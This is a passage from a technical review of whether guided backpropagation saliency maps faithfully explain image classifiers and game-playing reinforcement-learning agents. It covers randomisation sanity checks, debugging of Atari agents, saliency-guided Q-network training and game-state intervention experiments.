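But this does not show that the maps explain decisions. A network that only has to name the added shape can discard the digit in its convolutional layers. The guided map would then highlight the right object even if the later layers had no effect on the map. This fits the findings of Nie and colleagues, because Yona and Greenfeld used completely random networks for comparison and did not randomise the later layers separately. None of their tasks requires a network to detect two objects and use them for different outputs, as an agent must if it chases one object and flees from another.

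Their standard for passing is also low, because a visible difference on one task can make the sum non-zero even if the maps are identical on all the others. They judged the maps by eye and showed examples without similarity scores. They acknowledge that the test may be too weak to tell methods apart.

### Differences between networks

The result also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomised three object detectors, networks that locate and name the objects in a picture, and inspected the maps for 15 images. They gave points for signs of sensitivity, such as a change in texture, and deducted points for faults, such as acting like an edge detector. The group included Valdenegro-Toro, who had earlier co-written the defence of guided backpropagation for reinforcement learning.

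| Detector | Score of guided backpropagation | Map after randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | noise |
| SSD512 | 5 | resembles the output of an edge detector |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | checkerboard pattern |

The best score came from EfficientDet-D0, but it is not evidence for guided backpropagation. Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that this detector has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation acts like the ordinary gradient there. Their conclusions are inconsistent. They write that all the methods pass because the maps changed, but elsewhere they describe Faster R-CNN as failing and SSD's maps as insensitive to the weights. In a second experiment, they trained a detector on sonar images of marine debris with random labels and shifted boxes. Its guided backpropagation maps differed from those of the correctly trained detector, though for most objects only in strength and texture.

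Some other methods failed Adebayo and colleagues' test because of a step that is easy to remove. Integrated gradients, for example, ends by multiplying by the input's distance from the baseline, which puts a copy of the image into the map. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) left out this multiplication in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. The maps of an Inception network then looked random from the third step of the cascade, and their SSIM was almost half that of the usual version. Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the input, so its failure needs another explanation, for which Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite Sixt and colleagues.

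They also tested a language model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, where integrated gradients responded to randomisation with or without the multiplication. Conclusions drawn from photographs may therefore not apply to other inputs, which is a reason to test game-playing agents directly.

### How to measure the change

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) noticed that guided backpropagation does badly in cascading randomisation but well in another test. They divided photographs into patches, blurred the 30 most salient patches one after another, and recorded how far the network's score fell. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation identified patches that mattered more to the score than those identified by the gradient map or integrated gradients. The networks were ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0,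 which normally uses Swish units instead of ReLUs.

Binder and colleagues give two reasons for the disagreement between the tests. One is that the similarity measures reward noise. For two maps *A* and *B*, the SSIM of each window is the product of two factors. The first compares the maps' average scores and is never larger than 1. The second compares their patterns:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+C}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+C}$$

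where *C* is a small constant. If the covariance is zero, this factor is close to zero, and so is the SSIM. A useless method that gave every pixel a fresh random score would produce maps with zero covariance and pass with an almost perfect result. Binder and colleagues prove similar statements for rank correlation and for the squared distance between maps.

In their calibration, Adebayo and colleagues measured an average SSIM of 0.00027 between a gradient map and random noise, and 0.00023 between two random noise images. A low similarity after randomisation can therefore mean either that the map depends on the weights or only that it is noisy. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are known to resemble noise, so the fact that the gradient map passes the test is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it first appears.

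The other reason is that a network with random upper layers still shares its lower layers with the original. If those layers do not respond to a pixel, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map must leave that pixel blank both before and after randomisation. In a DQN with a random output layer, for example, the map should stay blank over parts of the screen that the convolutional layers do not respond to.

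Strongly active units also tend to remain influential when weights are randomised. Suppose one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and its total contribution to a unit in the next layer is positive. Binder and colleagues proved that, with random weights, the weaker group will contribute more at most about 3% of the time. Image regions that strongly activate the lower layers are therefore likely to remain prominent in the map. In networks with skip connections, signals can also bypass a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in a ResNet-34, the new class scores still correlated clearly with the old ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

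These arguments undermine the use of the test to rank methods, but they do not show that guided maps explain decisions. Sixt and colleagues found nearly identical guided maps for different classes in a single trained network, so the theorem about random weights cannot explain their result.

The blurring test also has a weakness. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, and blurring it usually lowers the score for the correct class, so a method that outlines prominent objects can do well without tracking how the network chooses between classes. Binder and colleagues accept that blurring produces partly implausible images and is not a perfect criterion. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether the map changes at all.

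*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) lists the order in which layers are randomised and the choice of similarity measure among the test's known shortcomings. It develops two revised versions of the test, which Hedström and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Sanity Checks Revisited*. Smooth MPRT uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of comparing maps with each other.

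Guided backpropagation might pass the second version. Trained convolutional layers remove background from its maps, so randomising those layers should bring the background back and make the maps more complex. But passing would show only that the maps depend on the convolutional layers, not that they depend on the layers that determine which class or action the network outputs.

### A test with two agents

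*Interpretability in Action* (2024) reports that the gradient map and SmoothGrad both pass Adebayo and colleagues' two tests on VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the input. The gradient map's pass is weak evidence because of the noise problem, and it does not show how guided backpropagation would do.

Yona and Greenfeld's experiment with digits and shapes could be adapted to agents by changing the reward, since an agent has no labels to shuffle. In a simple game, a coin and a gem of the same size and brightness would appear at random positions. One agent would earn a point for each coin and another for each gem. Both would have the same architecture and start from the same random weights. A third network would be a copy of the coin agent with all its weights randomised.

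Before making any maps, we would have to check that each agent ignores the other's object. If removing the gem changes the coin agent's actions, that agent uses the gem, and a map that highlights the gem would be correct.

All three networks then receive the same frames. These should come in equal numbers from both agents' games, since each agent will have seen more of the situations that its own behaviour leads to. For each frame, we would compute a guided map of the gap between the Q-values of the same two actions, such as left and right, and calculate the coin's share of the saliency:

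$$c=\frac{\text{saliency on the coin}}{\text{saliency on the coin}+\text{saliency on the gem}}$$

With absolute scores, *c* lies between 0 and 1. Using invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Coin agent | Gem agent | Randomised copy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The map redraws both objects, or is noise. |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Training affects the map, but the agent's goal does not. |
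| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | The map depends on which object the agent has learned to collect. |

This measure avoids the problem that Binder and colleagues found, because noise would give a share of about 0.5 for every network and so fail the test. The test should use many randomised copies, since a single random DQN has only 32 filters in its first layer and might favour one object by chance. Gradient maps and an edge detector would be useful comparisons.

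Even the last result in the table could come entirely from the convolutional layers, which may have learned to discard the object that earns no points. Randomising only the fully connected and output layers of the coin agent would test this. If *c* stays at 0.9, the map shows what the filters respond to, regardless of how the agent uses that information.

A harder version would give each agent a point for its own object and take one away for the other. Both agents would then have to detect coins and gems, and would differ mainly in how they use them. If guided maps only show what the convolutional layers detect, both objects should appear in both agents' maps. If the share still differed between the agents, that would be better evidence that the maps depend on how each agent uses the objects, but it would not be conclusive, because the agents might also have learned different filters. We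 would therefore need to randomise the later layers here as well.

Yona and Greenfeld's experiment comes close to this design and includes guided backpropagation, but it uses image classifiers. *Interpretability in Action* tests an agent, but with other saliency methods. It is unclear whether anyone has run the two-agent version with guided backpropagation.

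## Guided backpropagation in debugging and training agents

Developers have used guided backpropagation to find faults in agents and, more recently, to make masks that guide an agent's training. Rosynski and colleagues used it for debugging. Based on their experience with Atari agents, they claim that the edge-detector criticism does not apply to reinforcement learning.

### The agents and the six methods

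They trained agents on Breakout and on the more complex Seaquest, in which a submarine shoots fish, collects divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. A duelling DQN with four input frames and an actor-critic agent with three (trained with the A3C algorithm) played both games. A duelling network with attention and a second A3C agent, both with an LSTM, played only Seaquest. The attention agent scored highest on Seaquest, with 9,521 points, and most of the results come from it.

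For each pairing of agent and game, Rosynski and colleagues made gradient maps, guided maps and four kinds of Grad-CAM map. They designed two of these themselves, G1 Grad-CAM and G2 Grad-CAM:

| Method | Gradients that weight the feature maps | Multiplied by the guided map |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | ordinary | no |
| Guided Grad-CAM | ordinary | yes |
| G1 Grad-CAM | guided | no |
| G2 Grad-CAM | guided | yes |

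The researchers laid the maps over the game frames and judged them by eye. They called a method stable if its highlights were visible in most frames of a video, and unstable if the highlights appeared only in every fourth or fifth frame or less often. Guided backpropagation was the most stable method for all agents in both games. It also marked the oxygen bar and the collected divers in Seaquest, which Grad-CAM missed. The two methods that multiply the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map were unstable because Grad-CAM often gave inverted maps, with zeros on the objects, which erased the objects from the product.

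Stability in this sense does not show that a saliency map is faithful, because a map that only copied the input frame would also show the objects every time.

G1 Grad-CAM gave the most readable maps of the six methods when the attention agent was barely trained, after 325 episodes in which three quarters of its 250,000 actions had been random. The agent's rewards showed no learning until about episode 1,500, so Rosynski and colleagues conclude that G1 Grad-CAM can detect learning up to five times sooner. However, they did not make the same map for an untrained network. Objects might stand out even before training, because they applied the Grad-CAM methods mostly to the first convolutional layer, whose feature maps are filtered copies of the frame. For the same agent after 5,300 episodes, G1 Grad-CAM highlighted nothing.

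### Frame stacks and scaling

Guided backpropagation produces four maps for an agent that receives four frames, one for each frame. Rosynski and colleagues normally display the map of the newest frame. They also made maps of the three earlier frames for the duelling agent in Breakout, and a map of the frame nine steps back for the attention agent. They did not average the maps over the stack because positive and negative scores would cancel. Grad-CAM produces a single map for the whole stack because the first convolution has already combined the frames, and in Breakout this map showed the ball's recent path. The maps also helped them discover that the duelling agent's frames were stacked incorrectly.

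A video raises another question of display. Let $M_{t,i}$ be the score of pixel *i* at time *t*. If we scale by the largest absolute score, we can take that maximum from each frame or from the whole video:

$$\text{per frame: }\frac{M_{t,i}}{\max_j|M_{t,j}|}\qquad\qquad\text{per video: }\frac{M_{t,i}}{\max_{u,j}|M_{u,j}|}$$

Scaling the scores over the whole video made the highlights flash less and the transitions smoother than scaling each frame separately. Rosynski and colleagues found it the best way to see differences between the value and advantage streams. For example, if the largest scores in two successive frames are 0.1 and 2, per-frame scaling displays both at full strength. If 2 is also the largest score in the video, scaling over the whole video displays them at 0.05 and 1.

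They suggest that faint frames in a video scaled this way show states the agent has rarely visited. But the scores in those frames may also be small because the output is saturated, because little is at stake, or because the clipping has removed most of the signal.

For the A3C agents, the actor's guided maps were visible only after the scores were multiplied by 250, while the critic's maps needed no scaling. If the actor's maps were computed from the action probabilities, an actor that was nearly certain of its choice would produce maps this faint.

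### Faults that the maps helped to find

During development, the attention agent scored 3,000 to 3,500 points on Seaquest, about as many as a similar network without separate value and advantage streams, so the score gave no sign of a fault. But when Rosynski and colleagues made a guided backpropagation map for each stream, only the advantage stream appeared to have learned. The value stream's gradients were strong but chaotic. They then found two programming errors in the value stream, a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the streams.

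A duelling network can hide this kind of fault because only its advantage stream determines how it ranks actions. The developers could confirm the fault in their code, so the case is good evidence that mapping each stream separately is useful. It is weaker evidence for the guided rule in particular, because the developers print no maps of the faulty network and do not report whether its ordinary gradient maps looked equally chaotic.

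The other debugging case depends even less on clipping. An early A3C agent with bidirectional LSTM layers failed to learn, and its guided map was blank. Rosynski and colleagues started the backward pass from each layer in turn and found that only the first three layers were learning. When they replaced the bidirectional layers with ordinary LSTMs, the higher layers began to learn too. They had also printed the gradients at the output and found that they were zero, so ordinary gradients would have revealed the problem. A blank guided map is harder to interpret than a blank gradient map because clipping can empty the map of a working network, as it did for the three-pixel agent when the output was Q_right − Q_left.

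### Does the edge-detector criticism apply to agents?

The criticism comes from Adebayo and colleagues' tests on image classifiers. Rosynski and colleagues' best evidence against it comes from two Seaquest agents, the duelling agent and the A3C agent, which stayed at one depth and shot at whatever appeared to the left or right. In the guided maps, fish at that depth were bright, while fish above and below it had hardly any score.

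An edge detector would mark fish at every depth. The convolutional layers cannot easily explain the difference between depths either, because each filter has the same weights everywhere in the frame. Two identical fish at different depths would activate a filter about equally, so a map that depended only on which filters fired should show both about equally bright. The contrast probably comes from later layers, which have separate weights for each position. This is evidence that a guided map of an agent can reflect something learned after the convolutions, which we would not expect from the experiments on deep image classifiers. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that the fish in different rows had the same shape and brightness.

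The chaotic value map supports the same conclusion. In a standard duelling network, both streams receive the same convolutional features, so any difference between their maps must arise in the streams themselves.

The guided maps also changed with training. After 325 episodes, the attention agent's guided map was about as hard to read as its gradient map, but after 5,300 episodes it had strong scores around the objects. If guided backpropagation only copied the frame, the early map should have been clear too. The improvement does not show that the map tracks decisions, however, because convolutional filters also become better at detecting objects during training.

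These observations count against the idea that guided maps are independent of the weights, but they do not establish the broader claim that the criticism fails for agents. The criticism is based on a test that replaces learned weights with random ones, and none of the experiments that Rosynski and colleagues list does this. Huber and colleagues soon ran randomisation tests on Atari agents, but only for perturbation maps. Judging maps by eye is also a poor way to detect input recovery in these games, since the ball, the fish and the submarine stand out against plain backgrounds. Judging by eye is nevertheless common. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes saliency maps of agents as primarily an exploratory tool and points to a lack of systematic, quantitative analyses.

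In Breakout, the guided map marked the ball clearly but hardly marked the agent's own paddle, even though the duelling agent was well trained. Grad-CAM showed the paddle better. Although an edge detector would outline the paddle, its faintness is compatible with input recovery, because the calculation for random networks predicts that small objects will be brighter than large ones, and the paddle is much larger than the ball. If the agent relies on the paddle's position, the guided map is misleading whether or not input recovery explains the faintness.

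The guided map also highlighted the top of the Breakout screen, where a ball that breaks through the bricks bounces around and earns many points. Rosynski and colleagues infer that the agent had begun to understand where to shoot. The plain gradient map highlighted the same place. Atrey and colleagues had already tested a similar interpretation by changing the position of the tunnel through the bricks, and the saliency pattern did not persist.

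The Seaquest maps also do not settle what the agents had learned. Rosynski and colleagues believe that the duelling agent had memorised its routine and would cope badly if, for example, the fish began to swim diagonally. Its map fits that explanation, but it also fits an agent that ignores fish because they cannot reach the band where it stays. The A3C agent's ordinary gradient map showed the band too, so guided backpropagation was not needed to find it.

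They also respond to the objection by Greydanus and colleagues that gradients can point to physically meaningless changes, saying that this is not always a problem. But guided scores are not derivatives, so clearer guided maps do not answer the objection.

Part of the dispute disappears if we separate recognising an object from deciding what to do about it, as Rosynski and colleagues do. The duelling agent's value map marked the oxygen bar as it ran out, but the agent never learned to surface. By their account, a bright object in a guided map means that the network has learned to recognise that object. Critics who traced the maps to trained convolutional filters could accept much of this.

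### Maps and the chosen action

Rosynski and colleagues used Grad-CAM and G1 Grad-CAM, which they regard as action-specific, to look for a link between saliency maps and the agent's actions. They expected the maps to highlight a fish when the agent aimed at it or swam away from it, but they found no visible relationship.

Their choice of layer made this outcome likely. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight for the whole screen. If two identical fish activate the same first-layer filters, they get the same score, even if the agent is fleeing from one and ignoring the other. The negative result is therefore weak evidence about the agents. Rosynski and colleagues propose modifying guided backpropagation to make it action-specific but did not try it. A simple first step would be a guided map of the difference between two Q-values.

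*A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) applies Guided Grad-CAM to a policy with continuous actions. The policy network receives a camera image and measurements of the car's own state, and outputs the mean of a probability distribution for each action. The paper computes the saliency map for this mean, using Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer.

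Here the sign of the output matters. Suppose that positive values steer left, negative values steer right, and the mean is −0.4. Both parts of Guided Grad-CAM favour features that raise the output, so the map of this right turn would mainly show evidence for turning left. A map computed for the negative of the mean would show what supports the right turn.

### Negative scores around objects

In the duelling agent's Breakout maps, the map for an earlier frame had positive scores at the ball's position in that frame and negative scores around its current position. In the other agents' maps, positive scores on an object had a fringe of negative ones. Rosynski and colleagues noticed that better agents had stronger contrasts of this kind and offered a hypothesis. They compare the pattern to the Laplace operator, an edge detector based on second derivatives, whose grid of weights has a positive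 centre and negative neighbours:

$$\begin{bmatrix}0&-1&0\\-1&4&-1\\0&-1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

Backpropagation, they suggest, creates a similar grid that detects whole features instead of edges.

The first layer's weights provide a simpler explanation, because guided backpropagation does not clip the signal after it passes back through them. Imagine a filter that covers two neighbouring positions in two frames and detects movement to the right. Its weights are (1, −1) for the older frame and (−1, 1) for the newer one. If a white ball moves from left to right, the older frame is (1, 0), the newer frame is (0, 1), and the filter's response is 1 + 1 = 2. Suppose a positive signal of 0.5 arrives at this unit on the backward pass. The guided maps are then:

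| Frame | Left position | Right position |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Newer | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The older frame's map is positive where the ball was and negative where it is now, as in the Breakout maps. The calculation involves no second derivative. A filter that detects a small bright object might likewise have positive weights at its centre and negative weights around them, which would produce the fringe.

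The two explanations overlap, since a learned filter may well resemble a Laplace operator. One could test the simpler explanation by comparing the fringes with the first layer's filters, then randomising that layer alone. If the first layer's weights cause the regular fringes, the fringes should disappear, but they should remain when only later layers are randomised. The link between contrast and skill is also uncertain, because the agents differed in architecture as well as skill.

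### Saliency-Guided Q-Networks

In *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022) used guided backpropagation maps in training, aiming for agents that keep working when the background changes. Their method, SGQN, can use any saliency map, but they used guided backpropagation in all their experiments. They cite Rosynski and colleagues' finding that it gives good visualisations across several environments. They added SGQN to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions whose critic estimates a Q-value for each frame and action.

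The method first computes the guided map *M* of the critic's Q-value. It then turns the map into a mask that keeps the highest scores:

$$m_i=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } M_i \text{ is above the } \rho\text{-quantile of the map}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With ρ = 0.95, the mask keeps the input values with the top 5% of scores. The input is three colour frames of 84×84 pixels, or 63,504 values, so about 3,200 remain. Bertoin and colleagues used ρ = 0.98 for two tasks with small objects.

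The mask enters training through two added losses. The consistency loss compares the Q-values of the full frame and the masked frame:

$$L_C=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-Q(s\odot m,\,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, which turns everything outside the mask black. The method adds this loss, weighted by λ, to the critic's usual loss, which trains the critic to depend less on the pixels outside the mask.

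For the self-supervised loss, the method blends the frame with an unrelated photograph. A small additional network *P* receives the encoder's features of this blended frame τ(s) and has to predict the mask of the original:

$$L_{SL}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{BCE}\big(P(\tau(s),a),\,m\big)\Big]$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard penalty for wrong yes-or-no predictions. To keep this penalty low, the encoder has to preserve the location of the salient pixels despite the distraction. After training, the extra network can predict a mask without a backward pass.

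Bertoin and colleagues expect the losses to reinforce each other, because the consistency loss sharpens the maps and sharper maps are better targets for prediction. They acknowledge that there is no reason to expect the first masks to mark the right pixels. They think these masks act like random samples of the frame, and that neighbouring pixels are similar enough for a sample to preserve the necessary information.

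They tested SGQN on five simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk and balancing a pole on a cart. Agents trained for 500,000 steps against a fixed background. The easy test put videos in the background, and the hard test replaced the ground and shadows as well. These are the average scores, with SVEA, a method based on distorted training images, as the strongest rival:

| Agent | Training scene | Easy test | Hard test |
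|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC + consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC + self-supervised loss | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SGQN (both losses) | 938 | 906 | 747 |
| SVEA | – | 836 | 468 |

Training with both losses doubled the hard-test score of either loss alone, although adding the consistency loss did not improve performance in the training scene. On a task of spinning an object with a finger, SGQN scored 822 in the hard test, and no rival scored above 309.

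Results on a simulated robot arm were less consistent. SGQN had the best average on the task of putting a peg in a box, but in one of the three test scenes it scored −72, the lowest of any method compared. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) later reported averages of 42.0 for SGQN and 46.7 for SVEA on three arm tasks in the hard setting.

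### Whether better generalisation makes the masks faithful

The consistency loss changes the network to suit the mask, so these scores don't show that guided backpropagation finds the pixels that matter. If the loss becomes small, the masked frame gives nearly the same Q-value as the full frame, so the mask does contain what the critic needs on such frames. But training produced that agreement, so it isn't evidence that guided maps are faithful for agents trained in the usual way, such as those of Rosynski and colleagues.

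The mask may even hide important evidence. As defined above, it keeps the pixels with the highest signed scores, so it tends to remove evidence that lowers the Q-value. The three-pixel agent's guided map for Q_left was (1, 1, 0), with the enemy at the third pixel. A mask that keeps two pixels would erase the enemy and raise Q_left from −1 to 1. The consistency loss would be (−1 − 1)² = 4, and the easiest way to reduce it would be to make the agent less sensitive to the enemy. The critic's ordinary loss would counteract this if the enemy affected the reward. The five control tasks have no enemies, so they do not test this weakness.

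Bertoin and colleagues also did not train SGQN agents with other masks, such as ones made from true gradients, an edge detector or randomly selected pixels. The robot moves in front of a fixed background in the training scenes, so a map that only picked out conspicuous shapes might produce a very useful mask. An edge detector that performed as well as guided backpropagation would show that the gain came from emphasising the foreground. If guided masks clearly beat it, the case that the maps carry information about the critic would be stronger.

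In the ablations, SODA, which trains the encoder without saliency maps, averaged 836 and 430 on the easy and hard tests, more than the self-supervised loss alone. Combining SODA with SVEA, whose losses resemble SGQN's, gave only 801 and 401. So the masks probably contribute something that distorted images alone do not, but they may do so without being faithful.

*MaDi* (2023) instead uses a small network that learns the mask and chooses how many pixels to keep. It averaged 632 on the hard test in the comparison by Sun and colleagues, well above SVEA but below SGQN. Much of the improvement is therefore possible without a gradient map.

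Sun and colleagues also compared the agents' saliency masks with the pixels that belong to the task. SGQN and SVEA had almost the same F1 score (0.463 and 0.462), which penalises both missed and wrongly marked pixels. On another measure of the same masks, SGQN did slightly better, with 0.862 against 0.833. Yet SGQN scored 60% higher than SVEA in the hard test, so large gains in generalisation evidently do not require masks that match the task's pixels much better. Even a close match would mainly show that a mask is plausible, since people decide which pixels belong to the task.

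Plausibility also influenced the method's settings, because Bertoin and colleagues chose ρ after a quick visual search. On the pole-balancing task, lowering ρ from 0.98 to 0.95 reduced the hard-test score from 569 to 457. When they evaluated the finished agents, they avoided judging SGQN only by the map it had trained on. They also used Guided Grad-CAM and occlusion, which covers parts of the frame and measures the effect. Both suggested that SGQN relied less on the background than the other agents did. Guided Grad-CAM contains the guided map, so occlusion is the more independent check, though the published comparison covers only two tasks.

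### Later training methods

Sun and colleagues extended SGQN by applying the consistency loss to distorted frames as well as original ones. They also trained the agent to predict the next state and reward, and penalised it for acting differently when only the appearance of the frame changed. Their agents averaged 853 on the hard test. Their description of the saliency maps is ambiguous, because they refer to the "vanilla gradient method" and then to guided backpropagation in the next sentence, but give the formula for an ordinary derivative. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to check the code to find out which method it uses.

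Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, object to building explanations into training because methods such as SGQN cannot explain an existing agent without retraining it, which is expensive and may harm its performance. They instead leave the agent unchanged and train a separate network to find the input regions that are enough to reproduce its action.

Newer training methods also use other maps. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, train agents without rewards so that they can take on new tasks later. They keep the pixels where the gradient of the value function has the largest magnitude and train the encoder to predict the next state from them. Ranking by magnitude also keeps pixels that lower the value. For the three-pixel agent, whose gradient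 map is (2, −1, −2), a two-pixel mask would keep the enemy and drop the second pixel.

*XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses DeepLIFT, which tracks positive and negative contributions separately. The saliency maps come from a teacher network trained in simulation and then frozen, so the new agent's training cannot alter them. The paper's method varies the appearance of low-scoring regions more freely and preserves the structure of high-scoring ones. Any mistake in the teacher's map would affect which parts of the scene the new agent learns to ignore.

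## Checking maps by changing the frame or the game

We can run a stronger check on a saliency map for a game-playing agent than for an image classifier. To test whether a classifier relies on a dog, we can paint over the dog, but this damages the photograph, and the classifier only returns another set of scores. A game stores the position of every object and draws each frame from those positions. If we change an enemy's stored position, the game draws the new frame by its usual rules, and we can watch how the agent behaves over the next thousand steps.

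Suppose a map highlights the bricks in Breakout and leaves the score display blank. If the agent relies on what the map highlights, changing the bricks should change its behaviour and changing the score should not. Both tests are needed because a map that highlighted the whole screen would pass the first and a blank map would pass the second.

Atrey and colleagues built experiments on this idea after finding that only three of the 46 claims in their survey had direct experimental support. Two of those three claims came from Annasamy and Sycara, who had tested them by changing the scene. Annasamy and Sycara's maps suggested that a Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so they added a pellet next to a route it had taken in training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves. In Space Invaders they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting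 from the left and failed to clear it. In both cases the agent's behaviour supports the explanation, whether or not the maps were faithful.

### Turning a map into a hypothesis

Some published claims are too vague to test. One claim in the survey is that a Seaquest agent notices a diver but misunderstands it as an enemy and shoots at it. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could refute a "misunderstanding". A testable version might be that the agent acts the same way when an enemy replaces the diver.

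They propose writing every claim in one form:

$$\{\text{concepts } X\}\text{ are salient}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{agent has learned }\{\text{representation } R\}\text{ resulting in }\{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

In Breakout, the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. Each part of this explanation gives us something to change or measure.

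Atrey and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of change by what they affect:

| Change | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | yes | no | no | adding noise to the frame |
| Semantics-preserving | yes | yes | no | mirroring the brick pattern |
| Fat-hand | yes | yes | yes | moving the agent's figure elsewhere |

The term "fat-hand" comes from research on causality and describes an intervention that unintentionally changes more than its target. Most perturbation maps rely on distortions, but people use the maps to make claims about concepts such as tunnels. Testing such a claim requires a change that preserves semantics.

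Atrey and colleagues ran their experiments in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games whose state researchers can edit, on agents trained with A2C and the convolutional network of the 2015 DQN. They made plain gradient maps, perturbation maps using the method of Greydanus and colleagues, and object saliency maps, which measure how the output changes when a whole object is painted over in the background colour. They cite guided backpropagation but did not test it.

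### The tunnel in Breakout

In some saliency maps of Breakout agents, the tunnel through the bricks is bright, which suggests the agent aims at it. To test this, Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways while keeping the tunnel intact. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the high saliency should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the paddle and ball to the far left, but the original pattern did not return.

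This is good evidence against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are, but it does not show that the original map was unfaithful. An agent that always digs in the same place may learn to use a tunnel only there, and a faithful map of that agent should fade when the tunnel moves.

The experiment also measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still have aimed at the original tunnel. Editing the game does not guarantee a familiar frame either. The game can draw a wall with a tunnel on the other side, but the agent may never have seen one in training.

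### Score and enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, a game that resembles Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, and suggested that the agent was using the score to tell which moves came next. This could work because the game is deterministic.

They changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the agent for 1,000 steps, averaging over 50 samples. The score reset to zero at intervals, jumped to random values, stayed fixed, or counted down from 3,000. All four changes affected the agent's total reward, usually because it died early. The saliency of the score hardly changed.

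The maps were therefore right to mark the score, because changing it changed the agent's behaviour. But the strength of the saliency gave little indication of how much each change would harm the agent. The table shows the correlation between the change in reward and the change in the score's saliency:

| Displayed score | Object saliency | Perturbation map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset at intervals | 0.274 | −0.10 | – |
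| Random | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The gradient map has the highest correlation, but 0.286 corresponds to only about 8% of the variation. Even this may be partly an artefact, because when an agent died early, Atrey and colleagues set its saliency to zero and kept its last reward for the remaining steps, so a death could change both numbers at once. In the main text, they describe the object saliency correlations as insignificant for all but one of the changes, but by the p-values in the appendix, three of the four are significant at the usual 5% level. These p-values mean little because successive steps of a game are not independent.

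The third experiment tested the impression that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, distance and saliency were weakly negatively correlated for all five enemies in the perturbation map (−0.19 to −0.32), and more weakly in the gradient map (−0.06 to −0.15). When Atrey and colleagues moved enemies closer or farther away, the relationship nearly disappeared in the perturbation map. They conclude that distance has at best a very weak effect on saliency.

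In the table of results after these moves, the gradient map has a slope, a correlation and a p-value of exactly 0 for every enemy. A regression that shows no relationship has a p-value near 1. The saliency may never have varied, or the calculation may have failed, so these figures are poor evidence about gradient maps. The experiment also did not measure whether the agent avoided nearby enemies, the behaviour in the hypothesis.

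These numbers don't apply directly to guided backpropagation, but the warning about interpretation does. Guided maps may well be no more reliable for the score display in Amidar. Input recovery favours small, isolated shapes like the score's digits, so the digits could stay bright whatever number they show and whatever the agent does with it.

Huber and colleagues also point out that when a hypothesis fails, the experiment may not reveal whether the map was unfaithful or the person who read it drew the wrong conclusion. This approach takes a lot of human effort too, because people have to formulate each hypothesis and inspect the maps.

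### Blurring one region at a time

Greydanus and colleagues objected that gradients can point to changes with no physical meaning in the game, so they chose a change that has one. Their method blurs a small region, which makes the position of an object there less certain. Let *I* be the current frame, *A* a blurred copy of it, and *M* a mask that is strongest at the pixel under study and fades out around it. The altered frame is

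$$I'=I\odot(1-M)+A\odot M$$

The saliency of the region is half the squared change in the vector of logits *z*:

$$S=\tfrac12\,\lVert z(I)-z(I')\rVert^2$$

For the critic, the same formula uses the change in the estimated state value. They computed a score for every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80×80 frame, so one map requires 16×16 = 256 altered frames, while a guided map requires a single backward pass.

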